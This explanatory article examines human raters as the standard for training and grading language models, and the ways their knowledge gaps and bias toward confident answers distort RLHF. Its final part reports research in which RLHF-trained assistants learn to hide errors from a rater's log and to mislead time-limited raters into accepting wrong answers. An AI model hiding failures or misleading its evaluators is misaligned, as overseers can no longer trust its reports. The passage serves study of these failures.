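# Human raters as the reference standard for AI, and the limits set by what raters do not know

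## How human judgement becomes the standard, and what raters cannot see

Human raters judge the output of AI systems. A rater usually reads a question and two or more answers from a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), then records which answer is better. Developers use these judgements to train models to give answers that people like, and to grade the finished models. In both cases the rater's judgement is the reference standard, meaning that developers decide whether a system's output is right by comparing it with that judgement.

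A written answer, a source document or a computer check can also serve as the standard for judging an AI's reply, and no one needs a human opinion to check arithmetic. But much of what people ask chatbots has no such check, so someone has to read the reply and judge it. That person cannot mark down a reply for leaving out something they have never heard of.

### From a choice to a training signal

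*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the practice of training models on human choices to roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control. People can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, so developers mostly ask raters to compare answers. The records of these comparisons are called preference data. A rater may use a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The resulting data doesn't include the rater's reasons. The winning answer may also be incorrect, since it only has to beat the others shown, and they may all be wrong.

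InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early case that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons.

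No company can have a person read every answer a model produces during training, so the next step is to build a substitute for the rater. This is the reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to predict how raters would score an answer. It gives each answer a single number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians of the 1950s, turns two such numbers into a probability:

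P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. To train the reward model, developers take each recorded choice, work out the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater picked, and adjust the model's internal settings to raise that probability. (In technical terms they minimise its negative logarithm, averaged over all the comparisons.)

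The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point of their scale by hand. If every answer on the screen lacks the same thing, the lack cancels out and the preference data don't show it, whatever the rater knows.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point limits how much it can exploit quirks in the scoring. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human judged the answers, so what the raters knew and didn't know affected the model only through the reward model's scores.

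Some later methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data. Some developers now replace the human rater with a language model, called an LLM judge, and in mathematics, software can often pick the better answer by checking the result. Lambert says the exact mix of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

### The same judgements as the test

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on their contractors' choices, and again used raters' preferences as their main measure of whether it had improved. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

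To check whether the model had merely picked up the tastes of 40 people, the company hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data. This group ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The results are decent evidence that the model was not fitted to a few individuals. They reveal little about gaps in the raters' knowledge, because the second group came from the same vendors, took no screening test as the first had, and was not recruited in a way that would have given it knowledge the first group lacked.

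Inter-rater agreement, meaning how often raters give the same judgement, has the same limit. Training raters agreed 72.6% of the time and newcomers 77.3%, but these figures do not measure whether the judgements were right. The researchers partly examined that by testing the models on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions built around common misconceptions, and by counting invented facts in tasks such as summarising, where the rater has the source text. They conceded that these measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

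Developers of language technology have long used the same measure for both training and testing. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to machine translation in the 2000s, when developers trained systems directly on the automatic score used to rank them. This is convenient because a good test makes a good training signal. But if human raters miss something in training, raters with the same knowledge will also miss it in testing.

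### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Some mistakes are much easier to miss than others. Suppose an answer about the painkiller paracetamol gives the daily maximum as ten grams. Stating something false or unsupported, as this answer does, is an error of commission. A second answer gives the right maximum but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so a person taking both can overdose. Leaving out needed information like this is an error of omission.

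A rater who knows nothing about paracetamol can still catch the false figure by looking it up, but the missing warning gives the rater nothing to look up. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges reading clinical notes, says that a judge can cite the text of a false statement but has nothing to cite for an omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in language models of that year, which were poor at spotting passages missing from a document but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. Placeholders can't help a rater in the same way, because anyone able to put them in the right place would already know what was missing.

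Psychologists had found something similar in people long before. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with a catch-all branch for "all other problems". When the researchers left out major causes, people should have attributed more failures to the catch-all branch, but they were largely insensitive to the omission. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject corrected for the missing causes better than laymen did, though still not fully.

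People also seem to assume that features they aren't told about are good. In an experiment by Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, students read an advertisement listing four good features of a pen, then rated those features and four others it had not mentioned. Students in a neutral mood gave the unmentioned features 5.1 out of 7, not far below the 5.8 they gave the advertised ones. These ratings come from nineteen students judging a pen, so they are weak evidence about AI. Still, the result fits a larger literature on omission neglect, the tendency to treat a partial description as if it were complete.

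Mantel and colleagues list conditions that reduce omission neglect: expertise in the subject, criteria settled before reading, or a cue to look for gaps. A rubric, a written list of points on which to score an answer, gives the rater such criteria. Without one, the rater depends on memory. The checklist that OpenAI gave its raters in 2022 had an entry for invented facts and several for harmful content. It had none specifically for missing content, although a rater could mark an answer as failing to follow the instruction or breaking an explicit constraint.

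Comparing two answers can show a rater what one of them lacks, as when answer A mentions the cold remedies and answer B does not. Research on self-assessment suggests that this helps. *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) describes a study in which Deanna Caputo and David Dunning had students play word games and hunt for grammatical errors. The students judged their own performance far more accurately after seeing the solutions they had missed. But they had the experimenters' assurance that those solutions were correct, whereas a rater has no such assurance about an unfamiliar point in answer A and may take it for padding. If both answers omit the warning, comparing them does not reveal the omission.

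### Five points, three of them known

A small calculation shows what this does to preference data. A question needs five points for a full answer, and the rater knows three of them. Answer A gives all five. Answer B gives the three that the rater knows, in a more confident tone. Suppose the rater credits one mark for each point he or she recognises and adds half a mark for the tone, a stand-in for the bias toward confident answers that researchers have measured in non-specialist raters. A then scores 3 and B scores 3.5. Putting these into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

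P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.5 − 3)) ≈ 0.38

so the better answer wins about 38% of the time. A rater who knew all five points and had the same weakness for confidence would score A at 5 and B at 3.5, and would pick A about 82% of the time.

Without a bonus for tone, the first rater would pick each answer 50% of the time, because the two extra points earn no credit. The rater's preference therefore comes entirely from tone. The example also makes the harsh assumption that the rater gives no credit for unfamiliar points. If the rater gave each one a quarter of a mark because it might be right and relevant, the two answers would tie. At half a mark each, A would win about 62% of the time. However, giving this credit would reward invented points just as much.

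The natural response to doubtful judgements is to collect more of them. The effect depends on why the judgements go wrong:

| What each rater knows | One rater picks A | Majority of 11 picks A | Majority of 101 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 82% | over 99% | almost always |
| Three points | 38% | 20% | under 1% |

Raters who know all five points still pick B 18% of the time, because of haste, mood or a confident tone that sways them on a close call. Most of these errors are random and independent between raters, so they cancel out in a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. The theorem also applies in reverse, as the lower row shows. Raters who know three points are each more likely than not to pick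 the worse answer, so a bigger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

The same thing happens if developers keep the percentages instead of taking a vote. With 100 such raters, they would typically estimate A's share at between 28% and 47%, and with 10,000 the range shrinks to between 37% and 39%. The larger sample makes the estimate very precise, but it still measures what people who know three points prefer. A reward model fitted to these choices would place B half a point above A, just as the raters did.

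This is a shared blind spot, a gap in knowledge or evidence common to several raters, or to the raters and the system they judge. The gap can decide the outcome even if some raters don't have it. In a mixed pool, about 28% of the raters would have to know all five points for A to tie.

Real preference data contain both noise and systematic errors. Saphra and colleagues recall that human comparisons in translation contests often failed to produce a consistent ranking of the systems, which looks like noise. They also describe systematic errors. When developers ask for a single overall preference with little guidance, raters put fluency ahead of factual accuracy, and models trained on their choices do the same.

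People who all lack the same information may not notice the gap, as an experiment that did not involve AI suggests. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and colleagues (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read an article with three considerations for merging, three against and one neutral. A second group read only the neutral consideration and the three in favour, and a third read only the neutral one and the three against. People with a partial article rated their information just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as people with the full one. They were also somewhat more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65.

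Their recommendations followed the article they had read. Merging was favoured by 55% of those with full information, about 88% of those who had read only the case for it, and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. These shares imply that two people drawn at random from the fully informed group would agree about half the time, while two from the group that had read only the case for merging would agree nearly 80% of the time. Whether to merge a school has no answer key, so nobody in the study was wrong in the way that a rater can be wrong about a drug. But agreement and confidence both rose because information was missing, and one might hope to recognise a good judgement by those two signs.

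The study also bears on a safeguard in the InstructGPT work, where OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. That should work when raters can't read the language a question is written in, but a rater who knows only three of the five points in a complete answer, and thinks there are only three, has no reason to skip the task.

### What the rater is there to do

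A rater's ignorance counts as an error only if the rater was supposed to get something right, which is true of some rating tasks but not others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a useful way to distinguish these tasks. It describes three accounts of what raters contribute, called extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters stand in for the system's designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. The designers may overrule them at will, and can check them against answers they have marked themselves. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own judgements. On this account, a rater who misses two of the five points has made an error only if the designers would have noticed those two. If the designers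 also know only those three, the rater has reproduced their judgement perfectly. But if the designers want the model to be factually right, they should choose raters who know the facts.

On the evidence account, raters report on something independent of the designers, so the designers have reason to listen even when they disagree. If raters are reporting on a fact, ignorance is a genuine error, and developers should select raters for expertise and may exclude those without it. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dosage of a medicine. Coyne adds that designers know no more about such things than their raters do, so the designers' own marked answers may reflect the same gap in knowledge. Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether it finds a phrase offensive. A rater who knows no pharmacology may be an excellent witness on that question,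 because the only relevant ignorance is ignorance of other people's views.

On the authority account, raters are something like a small legislature. Their choice is binding because they are a random or representative sample of the public, and it settles questions on which reasonable people differ. Coyne suggests this approach for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. Ill-informed raters can't misread the standard, because they are setting it, but they can still decide badly, as an ill-informed legislature can.

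The evidence account is the one that fits the five-point question, and it is also where Coyne's advice needs a caution. Coyne considers inter-rater agreement a suitable check on factual judgements because agreement suggests convergence on a real standard. Coyne also uses Condorcet's reasoning to defend majority verdicts on facts, while acknowledging doubts about how far that reasoning holds. It fails when raters share a blind spot, because they can then agree simply by all lacking the same two points.

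Coyne mainly recommends collecting separate judgements on separate qualities, each from the raters suited to it, instead of one overall preference. People who know the designers' wishes could judge tone, and people who know the subject could judge factual content. In the example, developers could then at least see the half-mark for confidence and discount it. But if the same raters scored the content, they would still give both answers three out of three.

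## Non-specialist raters judging the accuracy of chatbot answers

The half-mark for confident tone in the five-point example was invented, but researchers have measured the bias it illustrates. *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which faults are reflected in the single quality scores given by crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, and whether these raters notice the faults when they look for them. The language models it used are long out of date, which makes its error rates obsolete but affects its findings about raters less.

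### Ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues listed ten faults that any answer should avoid: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting as if the chatbot were a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The list does not include leaving out something the reader needs.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research tasks. They had to be native English speakers with a perfect approval record, but they didn't have to know anything about the subjects. One group marked each answer yes or no for each of the ten faults. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. The 900 answers came from four language models and from human writers, and covered three everyday tasks: summarising a news article,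 describing a product, and explaining how to do something.

The researchers then used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Four faults had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of answers.

The raters who gave the scores may not have noticed the errors, which other people marked, so their scores don't necessarily mean that they care little about truth. The people who marked the errors also gave overall scores after working through the list, and in almost every category their scores tracked the errors more closely. Looking for mistakes seems to make raters give them more weight, although someone who has just ticked "factually incorrect" may also feel obliged to give a lower score.

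Raters also had difficulty separating one fault from another. In some pairs, the researchers included an answer to a different question. Raters scored it below its partner over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true and the instructions had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a first impression of the whole answer influenced every other mark.

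### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models different style instructions. One was to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to write with authority and persuade. A third asked for very simple language and a fourth for very technical language, while a fifth set of answers had no style instruction. Raters saw only the 1,500 answers. As before, one group scored quality and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

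Changing the style might affect the number of real mistakes, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own judgments as the "expert" standard. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
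| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in answers written with no hidden instruction. The proportion was more than half for cautious answers and less than a tenth for assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect, as crowdworkers marked 5.1% of the simple answers as wrong and 4.4% of the technical ones.

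The researchers' own figures come from 300 examples spread over five conditions, or 60 per condition before excluding refusals. The percentages in the table fit counts of about 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, which is too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The crowd's figures come from about five times as many answers, so the fall from 7.1% to 2.2% is better evidence that tone sways raters.

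The "experts" were three researchers in language technology with no special knowledge of consumer products or the subjects of how-to guides. They had predicted that tone would matter, and they conceded that their marks were not strictly unbiased. Their main advantage over the crowdworkers was probably time. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At the median rate of over £13 an hour, that allowed less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error (the researchers had dropped the three rarest).

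The crowd raters also missed faults that they could have spotted without looking anything up. They reported repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, compared with 10.5% for the researchers, and misrepresentation of the request in 2.6%, compared with 19.3%. Haste and the answers' persuasive tone therefore probably explain much of the gap, and more of it than lack of knowledge does.

The voting method may have widened the gap. In the first experiment, the researchers used the most common verdict among four raters and counted a tie as half an error. The second experiment had a similar set-up. If each rater has a 20% chance of spotting a given mistake, this method counts only about 10% of such mistakes on average. Condorcet's theorem also applies in reverse here, since majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

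Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Assertiveness may have raised the quality scores, or better answers may also have been more assertive. Either way, training on such scores is likely to reward a confident tone.

### Medical answers and lay readers

Medical questions come closer to testing ignorance itself, because a lay reader can't easily make up for missing knowledge by spending a few more minutes. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health platform. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. The researchers then showed members of the public an unlabelled mixture of the doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

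Readers called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers higher than the doctors' for being complete and satisfying (3.77 against 3.55 on a five-point scale), though that difference could be chance. An AI answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' verdicts on it were "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong.

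One of the questions shows the difficulty lay readers faced. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That reply sounds suitably careful, and a reader who has never heard of the drainage tube can't notice that the reply leaves it out.

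Readers found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', which may partly explain their preference. Physicians who didn't know the source of an answer rated AI and doctors about equally, but those who knew it rated the AI's answers lower.

### The Gemini contractor rule

One way to limit rating mistakes is to let raters decline tasks they don't understand. In December 2024 Google withdrew that option from some Gemini raters, who worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new ones, they were supposed to keep prompts that needed specialised knowledge, "rate the parts of the prompt you understand"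 and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. After the change, contractors could skip a task only if the prompt or response was missing altogether, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

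Google told Engadget that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. The company said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

A partial rating can record a good deal, since someone who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer ignores half the question, contradicts itself or runs to three times the length requested. The note is also useful because the developer learns from it that nobody competent has checked the medicine, and could then disregard the accuracy mark or send the answer to a cardiologist. Google didn't say in its statement what it did with the notes.

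But a note, like the old rule on skipping, covers only what raters know they don't know. Even raters who write a note can't say what is missing. The advice to rate only the familiar parts also assumes that raters can judge the parts separately, which Hosking's raters had trouble doing.

When a rater skips a task, the developer can at least count the missing rating, but a partial rating fills that gap with a score. Suppose a new version of a model makes twice as many mistakes about rare heart conditions but lays out its answers more neatly. Raters who can't see the mistakes will give it higher marks, and the average over thousands of ratings will rise. If the ratings only measured Gemini's performance, as Google said, the new rule would not have made the model less accurate, but it could have made a loss of accuracy harder to notice.

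### Crowds and experts in recent studies

Later comparisons mostly confirm that non-specialists are more generous than experts and worse at telling answers apart. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to thirty health questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences between the models and put ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. Lay raters found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

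The samples were small, and the physicians scored accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while the lay people scored trust, clarity and usefulness. Invented facts had also become rare by then. Physicians flagged none in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers and very few in Claude's, so the models differed mainly in subtler ways.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is about emotional support. Three experts in communication and a larger number of crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. They answered up to nine questions about each conversation, drawn from four rating schemes with 21 questions in total. Three of the schemes had already been published, and the researchers introduced the fourth. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of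 the 21 questions.

Under one scheme, raters judge whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings. Crowdworkers saw strong communication of such understanding in 50% of conversations, and experts in 20%. The experts often disagreed with each other on this question, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction matches the other results. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while another thought it validated those feelings.

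Crowdworkers still fell short of experts when they were trained or their ratings were averaged. The crowdworkers behind the 50% figure had an hour's training. Ratings were averaged in a different set of conversations, most of which had about three crowdworkers each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of experts typically reached 0.58, while the crowdworkers' average reached 0.33 with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, reached 0.60.

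It is less clear that the experts were right. On six questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare both groups' ratings with reports from the people who had sought support, and the crowd's ratings matched better than the experts' (0.33 against 0.11). The researchers suspect that crowdworkers and support-seekers were both being polite, which would make their scores similar. Still, in Coyne's terms, lay ratings may be better evidence of how a message feels, and expert ratings better evidence of whether it meets a professional standard.

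For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, sorted texts from 14 political science studies by written rules and had 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers do the same. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less often than recent models did. But all the groups tended to disagree over the same texts, and clearer rules raised agreement among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions. Some differences between crowdworkers and experts may therefore not be mistakes by the crowd, although a gap that runs in one direction on 18 of 21 questions is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

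There may be no mistake to find in matters of taste. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared passages by trained writers with AI imitations of well-known authors. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human passage for quality 82.7% of the time, and lay judges preferred it 44% of the time. The researchers then trained the AI further on each author's books, and the experts' figure fell to about 38%. They suggest that this training removed the clichés and awkward phrasing by which experts had recognised AI writing. If so, the experts' advantage came partly from knowing those faults, and it shrank when the faults disappeared.

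*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar split between 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (0.08 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.41 for the trained readers), but as a group they still favoured the AI's passages, which the trained readers did not.

Raters who call themselves experts are not always more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students of English, who were not native speakers, got 80.8%. The researchers think the crowdworkers misunderstood what Prolific meant by expertise in "English language" and had no training in linguistics.

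Subject experts can also miss errors when they do not know how AI systems tend to go wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists testing a system that answers questions about academic papers overlooked invented citations. The researchers attributed this partly to lack of time and partly to the specialists not knowing that language models commonly invent references.

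### The move to paid specialists

AI companies now spend heavily on expert raters. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, dismissed about 500 people from its largest team, most of them generalist "tutors" who sorted and explained data. It said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*. The Decoder reported that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, and that the company wanted experts in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported that xAI had paused this hiring by June.

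Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes recruitment firms such as Mercor and Surge AI that find bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers. In Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, Mercor's chief executive says the company has over 100,000 experts in its network and could place three to four times as many as it can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the pay suggests that demand is strong. The same report puts average earnings at $111 an hour on Mercor, against $31 for AI trainers in general.

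Experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. In *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, Prolific says it checks doctors and nurses against official registers, which is considerably better than asking people whether they are experts.

Some projects have also changed what they ask raters to look for. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, researchers hired experts at $250 an hour, recruiting separately for each of 30 academic subjects. They told the experts to identify omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones, an instruction Hosking's crowdworkers did not receive.

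It is hard to tell how much of this money goes into rating everyday answers, because job advertisements seldom name the developer and raters sign confidentiality agreements. Much of the specialists' work is of another kind. Dagens PS describes experts writing medical cases and legal questions hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answer. A Rutgers University account of Robert Wolfe's research describes AI labs buying complex demonstrations of professional work. Both kinds of work can teach a model things that a crowdworker could not, but neither has a cardiologist rating the answer to an ordinary user's question about heart pills.

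Generalists still check some AI output for accuracy. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reported that Mercor was offering up to $350 an hour for a psychiatrist to check a model's output against evidence-based standards, and $50 an hour for generalists to look for errors in AI search results, which can be about anything. The requirements for the generalist job included strong writing and reasoning skills and a "quality-obsessed mindset".

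## Training a model on the judgements of raters who cannot check

A rater who misses an error in a finished answer gives one wrong grade. If a developer trains a model on that rater's judgements, the model also becomes more likely to produce similar answers, and it can drift towards whatever the rater fails to notice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically for a rater who sees only part of what a system has done.

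### Rewarding what the rater believes happened

The rater in this theory compares two incomplete records of an AI assistant's work, such as log files. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened in each case and prefers the one that seems better on average under that belief. In other respects the rater is ideal, knowing exactly how good every outcome would be and making only the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula allows for.

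A course of events has a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs, to a rater who has read only the log. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so if the same events always produce the same log, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G (up to a constant, which makes no difference). Reinforcement learning then favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs.

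The rater can be wrong in either direction. If G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error, and if G is higher, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a system does, these satisfy a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If no system is both truly best and best-looking to the rater, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is truly best. The left-hand side is therefore larger for the system that looks best, so the right-hand side must be larger too. This means that the rater overestimates that system more, underestimates it less, or both.

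Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the system scores better with the rater and the rater overestimates it more. "Deceptive" here means that training systematically produces false beliefs, not that the system intends to deceive. The second failure is overjustification, in which the rater underestimates the system less but its true performance is worse, because it has given up something of value to look good. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that a system trained in this way must show at least one of the two failures unless it is truly the best.

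### An installation with a hidden error

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that depends on it. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The assistant can also add a standard instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the user would rather know about it.

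Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log lists the driver but not CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (a total of −5) or never tried to install CUDA (a total of 1), so the rater values that log at −2.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
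| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but training produces a policy that hides them. The rater scores a hidden failure as −2 when its true value is −5, an overestimate of 3 points. Hidden failures occur half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points.

With these numbers, honest logging scores higher only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. A rater who has never heard that error messages can be thrown away puts that chance at zero and values the trick at 6.0. That rater is like the one who knows three of the five points and thinks an answer with those three is complete.

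Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant ought to install the driver and stop, which earns 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failed installation values stopping at −4.4. Attempting CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater suspects an assistant that stops of hiding a failure.

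### When more feedback cannot settle the question

A natural repair is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can and can't see. Lang and colleagues prove when this is enough. Put the rater's beliefs into a matrix B, with a row for every log and a column for every course of events, so that each entry is the probability the rater gives to those events after reading that log. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards for individual states into a total for each course of events. The rater's choices then determine the true totals, up to a constant, if and only if

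ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The kernel of B (ker B) contains every change to the totals that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whichever log they read. The image of Γ (im Γ) contains every set of totals that some reward for individual states could produce. If both contain the same nonzero change, adding it to the totals from the true reward would leave all the rater's choices the same, so no number of further comparisons could reveal which reward was the true one.

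The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, adding 100 points to a success with the messages off and subtracting 100 from a success with them on would not change the rater's choices, but a system trained on the altered reward would always switch the messages off. Lang and colleagues ran a simulation with the numbers in the table and gave the learner a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, and the learner still hid the errors. In three other simulated cases, modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour when standard RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck.

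The theory depends on people rewarding what they believe about a system as well as what they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this by showing that priming people with different beliefs about a system's capabilities changed which of its actions they preferred. But the theory also assumes that raters hold a probability for every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues concede no real rater does. The rater they model also lacks only a view of the events. People who rate chatbots are more often in a slightly different position, where they can see everything but lack the knowledge or time to make sense of it.

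### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who were short of time, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct decisions.

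The models were small open models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on earlier human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the "general" one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming. In a pilot, students had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

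Human raters then judged 250 questions per setting, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Change in rater approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
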